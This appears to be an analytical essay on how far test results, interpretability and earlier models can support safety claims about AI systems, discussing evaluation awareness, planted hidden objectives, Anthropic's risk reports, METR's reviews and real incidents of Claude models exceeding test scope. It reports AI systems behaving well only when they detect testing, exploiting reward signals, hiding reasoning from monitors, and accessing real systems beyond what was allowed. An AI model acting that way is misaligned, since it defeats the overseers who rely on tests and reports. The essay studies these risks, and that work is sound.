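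Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, keeps the demand for hard tests but accepts that passing them supports the claim. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give Mayo's idea in one sentence: a test of a hypothesis is severe if the hypothesis, were it false, would almost certainly not pass. This concerns the second column of the table. (Mayo's full account also requires the result to fit the hypothesis well, which deals with the test that nearly everyone fails.)

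The two approaches differ over priors. Suppose only 1 in 100 systems of a new kind is safe, and one of them passes the test in the table's first row. The odds that it is safe rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so it is still about 91% likely to be unsafe. Someone who looked only at severity would report that it had passed a fairly severe test. Mayo answers such objections by denying that the share of true hypotheses in a pool is the probability that the particular hypothesis being tested is true. Nobody knows that share for a new kind of model anyway. But a regulator still has to act, and it would be reckless to ignore a well-founded suspicion that most such systems are unsafe.

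In practice, both approaches lead testers to list the ways the claim could be false and, for each one, to look for a test the system would fail if the claim were false in that way. A single test rarely covers them all. Fifty-nine recommended removals without a mistake, on randomly chosen patients at the London hospital, are a severe test of whether the ventilator system's error rate there is above 1 in 20, but they don't test what happens once nurses change how they sedate patients. No test is severe against one of Goodman's rival hypotheses that departs from the expected pattern only after testing ends.

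### Planted faults

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires an estimate of how often unsafe systems pass, which a test score alone doesn't provide. Researchers can get one by planting a known fault in some models, leaving others unaltered, and giving all of them to evaluators who don't know which are which. The share of faulty models that the evaluators catch is the test's power. The unaltered models show how often the evaluators raise false alarms, which matters because evaluators who flagged every model would also catch every fault.

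Suppose evaluators catch 18 of 20 planted faults and clear all the healthy models. The estimated pass rate for unsafe systems is 10%, as in the first row of the table. But with only 20 faults, the true rate could be as high as 28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The likelihood ratio would be about 3.5, and a pass would raise the odds that a system is safe from 9 to 1 to only about 32 to 1.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind experiment with a planted fault. The researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the programs that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

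This is encouraging, but three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. All the teams also examined the same model with the same fault, so adding more teams would only improve the estimate of how often people find that fault. Estimating a likelihood ratio for a safety case requires tests on many different faults, and on healthy models to measure false alarms.

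It also needs the planted faults to be about as hard to find as natural ones, but they could be easier or harder. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of extra training, which may leave it shallow and easy to spot, whereas a fault that developed over the whole of training could be bound up with much else the model does. On the other hand, the people who plant faults try to hide them, while many natural faults are accidents that nothing conceals. If a skilled team tries hard to hide faults and the evaluators still find nearly all of them, that is good evidence that the evaluators can also find accidental faults and faults hidden no more cleverly than the team's own.

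### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

A natural fault would be especially hard to find if it made a system behave well whenever there were signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states a theorem about such systems. It runs as follows:

1. The evaluator sees only the model's behaviour, and only in a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses about the model include some on which its behaviour depends on signals that go with testing, such as the format of a prompt.
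3. Two of the hypotheses agree on every interaction in the test and disagree on some interaction outside it.
4. The probability of a test record depends on the evaluator's questions and on how likely the model is to give each answer. The two hypotheses agree about those answers, so they give every possible record the same probability.
5. No rule that uses only the record can therefore tell the two hypotheses apart.

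Good behaviour in the test shows only that the model fits one of a class of hypotheses that all predict the same test behaviour. The likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses in that class is exactly 1, so the result is not evidence for one over the other.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. A rule that turns bad on a certain date also satisfies that assumption, and step 4 doesn't use the second assumption at all. As logic, the theorem adds little to what Goodman and Arvan had already argued about finite evidence. It does contribute a mechanism, which is that test prompts look different from ordinary ones and a language model can use the difference. The mechanism also implies that running more tests with the same signals is a waste of time.

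Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava whether or not it sees guardrails. Another follows the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a short cut through the lava. In 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. No number of further tests with guardrails would have exposed the second agent, but a few without them would have, just as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

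#### Imperfect recognition

The theorem covers systems that never slip up in a test. Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound for systems that recognise tests imperfectly. The total variation distance between a model's behaviour in tests and in use is at most √(2I), where I is the information the model's surroundings carry about whether it is being tested. If the best possible guess is right 75% of the time, I is about 0.13 (using natural logarithms), so the rate of any behaviour can differ between tests and use by at most 51 percentage points. If the best guess is right only 51% of the time, the limit is 2 points. Making tests look more like ordinary use therefore limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between the two, even if some signs of testing remain.

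Testing is also likely to expose a system that misbehaves whenever it guesses that it is in real use, if it often mistakes tests for real use. If it makes that mistake in a quarter of tests, its chance of getting through 20 tests without misbehaving is 0.3%. A more cautious system could misbehave only when it sees a sign that almost never occurs in tests. If the sign occurs in 1 test in 1,000 and in 1 real conversation in 10, the system has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests and then misbehaves in a tenth of its real conversations.

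#### The demonstration

To show that language models can satisfy the assumptions, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model to answer with one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and another when told that it was deployed. It switched correctly every time on new questions. When the instructions were reworded, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them. The switch depended on particular words rather than on a general grasp of what a test is. Even so, the rewording hardly exposed the deployed behaviour, because the model gave the "deployed" label only once.

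Santos-Grueiro uses the demonstration to answer the objection that training favours simple behaviour and so would not produce a model that behaves one way in tests and another in use. Ordinary training produced such a model easily, but the training examples were designed to teach that behaviour, just as Tom Goldstein rewarded networks for failing on new data in his experiments. The demonstration shows that a language model can behave this way, but not how likely this is when nobody trains for it.

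#### What tests are still worth

Passing a test can still be evidence of safety when some unsafe systems recognise tests, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude otherwise. Suppose that safe systems always pass, that a fifth of unsafe systems recognise any test and pass it, and that the rest pass each test independently 10% of the time. If the odds that a system is safe start at 9 to 1, they rise to about 32 to 1 after one pass and about 43 to 1 after two. They can never exceed 45 to 1, however many tests the system passes, because the unsafe systems that recognise tests would pass them all too.

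Testing has still raised the probability of safety from 90% to nearly 98%. It has also changed what is left to worry about, since almost all of the remaining 2% now belongs to systems that recognise tests. Past that point a developer gains more by looking for signs of recognition, or by removing the signals, than by running the same tests again. It can also check a random sample of real conversations after they have happened. A model has no way of knowing which ones people will check, so it can't behave well only in those. (This finds harms after the event, which is too late for the worst of them.)

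### Signs of test recognition in current models

The figure of one fifth in that calculation is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one, though researchers have measured several related things. They use "evaluation awareness" both for a model's ability to recognise tests and for a change in its behaviour when it does, but only the change in behaviour threatens a safety claim.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models of up to 32 billion weights, from seven families. In one experiment, the models had to classify chat transcripts as coming from a test or from real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions improved recognition much more reliably than making it larger.

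Much of this ability was a response to format. In a second set of prompts, some real questions were laid out like tests and some test questions were laid out casually. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well before performed at chance level.

Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures, covering recognition, behaviour and internal signals. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was statistically significant. With about 35 models, they would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 more often than not, so some measures may still be weakly related. But if all six reflected one underlying trait, most of the correlations should have been easy to see. A developer who reports that a model has low evaluation awareness therefore has to say which measure they used.

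Only one correlation was clear. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their answers to harmful requests less when the researchers described the situation differently (a correlation of −0.79, which model size did not explain). This is reassuring on the face of it, but the sample did not include the frontier models that safety cases are mostly about.

#### Suspicion of what?

A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that the user may be testing it. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) show that a model's refusal rate can vary with the kind of test it mentions. From a larger set of harmful requests, they chose the 55 that most often led the model Qwen3-32B to mention a possible test, and collected 500 answers to each. The model refused 35% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 43% when it described a test of its abilities, such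 as following complicated instructions, and 80% when it described a test of its limits.

Zhuang and Aranguri also pushed the model's internal activity in the direction associated with being tested. Among answers that mentioned a test, the share that described only a test of limits then fell from 44% to 19%. A developer who tracked only how often the model suspected a test would miss this large change in the kind of suspicion that goes with refusal. To see whether suspicion causes the refusals, they also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but they report opposite effects in the paper's results and discussion, so the question remains open.

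#### Correlation and cause

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six recent models on eleven tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction to a robot would cause harm because of something in the scene. For example, a colleague asks the robot to mix a buffer solution, but the two bottles on the bench contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The models were given each task in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

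DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, the benchmark understates how often the model would act unsafely in real use. For example, if the model were suspicious in a third of its test episodes and never in use, the test result would be 5 percentage points too low.

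There are at least two other explanations. One is the mix of settings. Across the models with visible reasoning, suspicion was more common when the model gave a single answer (19% of episodes) than when it controlled the robot step by step (6%). Across all six models, single answers were also safer, with unsafe actions in 21% of episodes, compared with 43% under step-by-step control. There were four single-answer settings and two step-by-step ones, so even if suspicion had no effect, about 24% of suspicious episodes would be unsafe, compared with about 29% of the others. This difference is a third of the observed gap. The mix of settings may explain more of the gap, because DeepSeek's results varied much more between settings, from 2% unsafe in chat to 80% in the simulator.

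The other explanation is that the hazard is a common cause of both the caution and the suspicion. A model that notices bleach next to acid has a reason to refuse, and also a reason to think that someone has set up the scene.

Suspecting a test can even make a model less safe. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response, but that it was probably expected to pour the bleach into the acid, and it did so. Alt concludes that suspicion does not seem to influence outcomes systematically. The two GPT models, which had the lowest rates of unsafe action, rarely returned their reasoning, so we can't tell whether suspicion affected their actions.

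To separate cause from correlation, researchers have to change the signs of testing while keeping everything else the same. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Adding a sentence that said a grader would assess the answer reduced this to 13.2%. The sentence caused the drop, which is in the direction that makes tests misleading. However, a sentence saying that the situation was real reduced compliance even more, to 12.2%. If the models had been behaving well because they were being assessed, the second sentence should have raised compliance. Perhaps both sentences made the models more careful.

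### Evidence from inside the model

Two models can give the same answers in every test but compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro points out that the theorem covers only inferences from behaviour, and that a record of the model's internal activity could distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. This is the main argument for using interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, as evidence of safety.

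There is some evidence that a model's internal activity can distinguish a test from real use even when its answers do not. Nayan and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether a question concerned a test or real use. When they reworded the questions, one model's accuracy in answering them fell from 58% to 34%, but probes trained on the original wording still had an AUC of at least 0.98.

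A probe like this would not by itself help to decide whether a model is safe, because a harmless model may also register that it is being tested. If safe and unsafe models both contain the signal, finding it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. An assessor needs to know whether the signal affects what the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the weaknesses of probes that they detect correlations rather than causes.

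Intervening on the signal is a better test. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nayan and colleagues added or subtracted the pattern of internal activity that goes with tests. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random patterns of the same size had no such effect. But the model became riskier when pushed towards "test" and safer when pushed towards "real use". So in this model the signal has a causal effect on safety, but in the opposite direction to the one people worry about.

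#### Whether interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that internal evidence can stand on its own. They are concerned with claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers identify an internal state as, say, a belief because it plays certain roles. It tends to be accurate, it fits with other such states, and it guides what the model does.
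2. Other states can play the same roles. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial without believing in it.
3. What separates belief from acceptance is how the state changes when the evidence or the stakes change.
4. To see that, one has to observe behaviour in many different circumstances.
5. So internal findings need behavioural evidence before anyone can say what they are findings of.

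The history of "truth" probes supports Friedman and Duede's argument. Some early probes separated true statements from false ones well but failed when other researchers tried sentences containing "not", which showed that they had not detected truth in general. Friedman and Duede also borrow an example from neuroscience. Researchers had stimulated weakly electric fish with electrical signals that covered the whole body. Only after watching the fish hunt did they realise that prey produce a local signal. When they used local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

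They accept that work on mechanisms is worth doing, but do not think it is the most important part. They propose testing behaviour severely across a wide range of conversations, tools and instructions. Santos-Grueiro's theorem is a problem for this proposal, because a model may recognise all of those as tests. They acknowledge that models that behave differently when observed raise further design questions, which they leave open.

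The two positions differ less than they seem to, because researchers can use behaviour to establish what an internal signal means without relying on the behaviour that is in doubt. They can calibrate a lie detector on models trained to lie, or on cases where they already know the answer, and then apply it to a model whose honesty is uncertain. If the detector finds no sign of lying, that can be some evidence of honesty even if the model's answers in tests can't be. But this again assumes that natural faults produce internal signals like those of the faults in the calibration set. Nayan and colleagues recommend relying on internal checks only after the behavioural controls have passed.

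#### Alarms and silence

Internal evidence is also better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". As an invented example, suppose a monitor that reads internal activity raises an alarm for 40% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones, and a model is thought 90% likely to be safe. An alarm multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 40, making it about 82% likely to be unsafe. If there is no alarm, the odds that it is safe are multiplied by only 1.65, from 9 to 1 to about 15 to 1.

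Anthropic's own assessment is similarly guarded. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability researchers used to mainly try to fully understand how networks work, and now concentrate on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get. Translating internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

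Part of Lindsey's reason for the change is that reading what models write while they reason is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Developers have relied heavily on this method, and Alt and Zhuang and Aranguri also used it to detect suspicion of a test. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As this continues, the lack of any mention of a test in a model's written reasoning will be weaker evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

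## Inferring the safety of a new, more capable model from earlier ones

Reading a model's written reasoning revealed a good deal about earlier models and reveals less about the newest ones. Any evidence that developers carry over from one model to the next can lose value in this way. They carry it over because a new model has no record of its own on the day they decide whether to use it. The usual argument is:

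- The developer's earlier models, which many people have tested and used, did not cause the harm in question.
- The new model resembles them in every respect that affects whether it causes the harm.
- So the new model probably won't cause it either.

The argument about the ventilator system had the same form, but its sample was much larger and consisted of patients rather than models. A company may have a billion recorded conversations with ten earlier models, but they count as only ten cases for a claim about the eleventh. Ten harmless models out of ten are compatible with one model in four being harmful (26%, at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three). Even that figure assumes that all eleven models are independent draws from one distribution, whereas developers build each model by changing the last and want the new one to be different. Nearly all the support for the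 claim therefore has to come from the premise that the new model resembles the earlier ones.

### Which models belong together

In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which had flown many times without trouble. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so one number in the software grew too large for the memory allotted to it, and the guidance computers shut down. The software had the same fault on Ariane 4, but that rocket had never flown fast enough to trigger it.

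A new language model belongs to many classes, and those classes have different safety records. For example, it may belong to the class of one company's models, none of which has caused a catastrophe, and also to the class of models that can break into real computer systems, which has few members and a short history. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class to rely on the reference class problem. A shared brand name does little to solve it. A finding about one Claude model may not hold for the next if "Claude" covers models with different training and abilities, as "wax" covers different mixtures of hydrocarbons.

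Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to draw such a boundary in its first risk report, a pilot written in the summer of 2025. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Opus 4.1 fell within the scope, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, and both were already on sale when METR published its review in late October.

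A gain in capability matters because a model usually needs both the disposition and the ability to cause harm. If the earlier models lacked the ability, their clean record is no evidence about their disposition. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a developer's training method gives all its models harmless dispositions, and that otherwise each model able to cause the harm does so with probability one half, independently of the others. Five earlier models have caused no harm. That record raises the odds to 128 to 1 if all five were able to cause it, but leaves them at 4 to 1 if none were.

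| Earlier models able to cause the harm | Odds that the dispositions are harmless |
|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 3 | 32 to 1 |
| 5 | 128 to 1 |

When none of the five models could have caused harm, their clean records don't change the odds. Testers can learn more by looking for attempts as well as harms, since a weak model might try to cause harm and fail. But a model that never has an opportunity may never try, so the absence of attempts is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

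### Whether models hold still long enough

Some people in AI safety doubt that induction suits this subject at all. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Induction works on things that stay the same while people generalise about them. Swans do not become another species while someone is counting the white ones.
2. Developers change their models deliberately and fast, and increasingly use the models themselves to do it.
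3. So by the time researchers have established something about "language models", the words refer to different things.
4. Conclusions about the safety of models therefore expire quickly.

The first premise is too strong, because induction only needs some feature that stays constant, or changes in a regular way, while the object changes. Flu viruses change every year, yet virologists can recommend a vaccine for the coming winter because antibodies attach to the virus's surface proteins in the same way each year, and virologists can track how those proteins are changing. They sometimes predict badly, and in a poor season the vaccine has prevented only about a fifth of cases, but evidence from earlier years still helps them choose.

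Some properties of language models change predictably with scale. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI's researchers accurately forecast its average error at predicting text, using training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But nobody has found an equally dependable law for how often a model does something harmful.

A model's faults can also persist in its successors. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to lax operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier models' system cards, the technical reports it publishes with each release. A reader of those cards who expected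 the faults to recur would have been right, but the cards were a poorer guide to the consequences, which depended on what the newer models could do and what they were connected to.

This persistence counts against the third step of the objection, but a weaker form of the conclusion still holds. A finding about models stops holding when a feature it depends on changes, and developers often don't know which features those are. To find out more, a developer could record a forecast before training a new model, using its predecessors to estimate how often it will lie, cheat on tasks or exceed its instructions, and then compare the forecast with the results. A run of accurate forecasts over several generations would be evidence that the method carries over to new models, but only for behaviour that people can feasibly observe.

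### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made that limit central to a well-known argument for pessimism. In a 2022 essay Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. MIRI repeats the point in *The Problem*, an introduction to its views from 2025. The argument can be set out like this:

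1. At some point developers will run a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe if it were misaligned.
2. All the evidence they have before then comes from systems whose failures people could survive.
3. Those systems differ from the new one in ways that affect whether the methods for keeping them safe still work.
4. If the methods stop working on the new system, there is no chance to correct them.
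5. So the methods have to work the first time, on a kind of system on which nobody has tried them.

However gradually developers progress, some model will be the first that could do irreversible damage. But the first uses of many new technologies go well. How worrying the first such model is depends on the third premise, which gradual progress does affect.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that safety methods stop working somewhere between today's models and the first one that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. If developers cover the distance in a single jump, they take the whole 10% risk on a model whose failure nobody could survive. If they take ten equal steps instead, each carries a risk of about 1%. People could survive a breakdown in any of the first nine steps and repair the methods, which leaves a risk of about 1% at the last step. This improvement requires that the last step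 is no different in kind from the others. It also requires that people notice a breakdown soon after it happens, because ten steps are as risky as one if breakdowns stay hidden until a model is powerful.

MIRI disputes both conditions. *The Problem* argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything, do not arise naturally in weaker systems. It compares training with evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat that led them to nutritious food. Their diet would not have revealed a problem with that taste until people could manufacture junk food. MIRI also expects few intermediate cases, citing Go, where programs went within about a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Its researchers put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene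 soon.

MIRI's own examples partly count against its argument, though. As warning signs, it cites models that deceived their evaluators in experiments and did it badly. If so, at least one of the problems MIRI fears most appeared in weak systems, where researchers could study it. MIRI answers that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. Training a model until the signs disappear may leave the cause in place, and observers may conclude from a clumsy first attempt that the whole category is harmless. Both mistakes are possible but avoidable, so they are a reason to lower our estimate of what weak systems can teach us, but not to zero.

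The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar reply to Yudkowsky in 2022. Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. He expected a great deal of what people learn from ordinary trial and error on weaker systems to carry over. The moon landing is an example that favours this view. Nobody had landed there before July 1969, but two months earlier another crew had flown the landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, and the physics of the remaining distance was well understood.

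In a 2025 essay about giving AI systems safe motivations, Carlsmith accepts that good behaviour has to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones without room for mistakes. Developers first have to make sure that a model's good behaviour is not a pretence. If it isn't, the rest is an ordinary question about generalisation, which researchers can study for as long as they like on inputs where a mistake does little damage. They can train a model in one range of situations, test it in another that differs from the first about as much as having real power differs from being tested, and see what transfers.

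This division helps because it replaces one vague leap with two questions that people can investigate, though neither is settled. Pretence is hard to rule out in systems that can recognise a test, and nobody has shown how to measure whether a harmless change of situation is "about as much" of a change as the dangerous one. Engineers could calculate what the last 15 kilometres of the moon landing would require, but no such calculation exists yet for a model that gains real power over people.

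It is hard to say how much more capable one model is than another, even when both already exist. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists the results of Anthropic's comparison between its Mythos 5 and an internal model it calls Model 2. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz puts at about a month's progress. On a test of how far a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, the score rose from 50.3% to 62.8%. Model 2 is a small step forward by the general index, but the second test suggests a large gain in the ability that would do most to speed up later advances.

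### How Anthropic's risk reports use earlier models

In its reports since the pilot, Anthropic has used inference from earlier models along with other kinds of support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, have nearly the same structure. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", but higher than for previous models. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

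| Ground | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | August 2026 (Mythos 5 and Model 2) | What would undercut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | Experience with them makes serious misalignment unlikely | The same | A fault in earlier models that nobody noticed |
| Training | Incentives in training don't favour it, and it is hard to produce subtly misaligned models even on purpose | Experiments with deliberately bad training, and a review of the actual training | Training that rewards bad behaviour by accident |
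| Alignment tests | They found no dangerous, coherent goals | They make unknown, widespread misalignment unlikely | A model that behaves better in tests than in use |
| Limited capability | The model could not undermine the tests | The models are unlikely to be able to misbehave covertly | A gain in capability |

The August argument from earlier models runs roughly as follows. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 in much the same way as their less capable predecessors. If those predecessors had been severely misaligned across a wide range of situations, they could not have hidden it, and Anthropic would have noticed. It noticed no such misalignment, so the new models probably don't have it either.

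The weakness of the earlier models strengthens the inference here. Their clean record shows little about harms they were incapable of causing, but weak models are also bad at concealment, so any general bad disposition should show in minor misbehavior. The argument then depends on similar training giving a more capable model a similar disposition. Anthropic concedes in the report's limitations that this may not hold, since relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

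The four grounds also depend on one another. Mowshowitz notes Anthropic's acknowledgement that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert abilities. The earlier models' clean record and the test results would then be less informative. A capability gain most directly threatens the premise that models lack such abilities, so the argument as a whole can weaken from one generation to the next even as the number of well-behaved predecessors grows. In April, Anthropic narrowed one such inference three days after publishing it in the update on Mythos Preview. It revised two passages to make clear that they concerned alignment failures like those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks.

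#### Why the rating rose in August

The executive summary of Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 mistakenly described the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June, to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, it raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

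On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In all these cases the testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with Anthropic's generally released models.

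The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and concludes that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence. That contrast seems mistaken. The incidents did little to rebut the claim that catastrophic risk was very low, since none was a catastrophe or came close. But they were evidence that Anthropic understood its models, and its own ability to notice trouble, less well than it had thought. This undercut its argument, so a less confident rating is a reasonable response.

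Mowshowitz questions the assumption that Anthropic would notice signs of serious misbehaviour, which the case for low risk relies on. Anthropic discovered that its test environment was open to the internet only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this first search, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of relevant ones, which the company came across in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

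So when Anthropic counted experience with its models as evidence in February, that experience already included an incident the company didn't know about. A record with no known incidents is weaker evidence than a record with no incidents, because incidents can go unnoticed, like the half of the chatbot's harmful answers that its reviewers miss.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is much better evidence than the first scan gave. However, finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so other kinds of incident might be harder to find.

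### Conclusions accepted, arguments doubted

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot and has repeatedly accepted a report's conclusion while criticising the argument for it. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main objection was that the alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could recognise them as tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident in the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

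The same thing happened with a different part of the February report, on the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since.

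A reviewer can reasonably reject an argument and still have good independent grounds for its conclusion. But nobody had evidence from weeks of public use when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. That evidence supports a safety claim about the model while it stays unchanged, much as an aircraft's first months of service support a claim about the next few. It does little to support a claim about a more capable successor.

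METR's agreement is also weak evidence that Anthropic's way of assessing risk is reliable. Someone who had declared the catastrophic risk of every new model since 2023 to be low, without looking at any evidence, would have a record as good as Anthropic's, because none of those models has caused a catastrophe. When the feared event is rare, correct verdicts of "low" hardly distinguish a careful method from one that ignores the evidence. The criticisms of particular steps are more informative, because they would still apply to the next report even if this one's conclusion is true.

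Reviewers can only criticise the steps they can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but made no redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, puts the result under a heading stating that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

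METR had much wider access for the August section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't fully check either judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that other developers wouldn't see it. METR also reports that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure what to make of it.

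The disagreement over the threshold matters for every inference from an old model to a new one. If AI is already speeding up AI research substantially, each model is likely to differ more from the last, and people will have less time to observe it before the next one is released.

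## Grounds for trusting a system more capable than its evaluators

Readers who can't see the evidence Anthropic redacted have to decide whether to trust METR's judgement of it. Philosophers use the term "epistemic deference" for accepting a judgement because of who or what made it, without being able to check it. Evaluators face the same decision when the judgement comes from an AI system more capable than they are. Suppose the company behind the ventilator system uses a language model to look for dangerous faults in its new software. The model is far better at finding faults than any of the company's engineers, and it reports none.

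A model's report that a system has no faults could be false because the model missed a fault or because it found one and withheld it. Trusting the model's competence means expecting it to find faults, and trusting its motive means expecting it to report them. Evidence that it can find faults may be no evidence that it will report them. A gain in ability can strengthen the case for trusting its competence while weakening the case for trusting its motive, because a model that finds more faults can also better judge which ones nobody else will notice.

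### How a layperson can trust an expert

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that deferring to an expert can be rational even for someone who has no evidence for the claim and couldn't understand it. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim, then B has good reasons to believe it too. B's reasons are about A, for example that A carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number, so either nobody knows the result or people can know things through one another.

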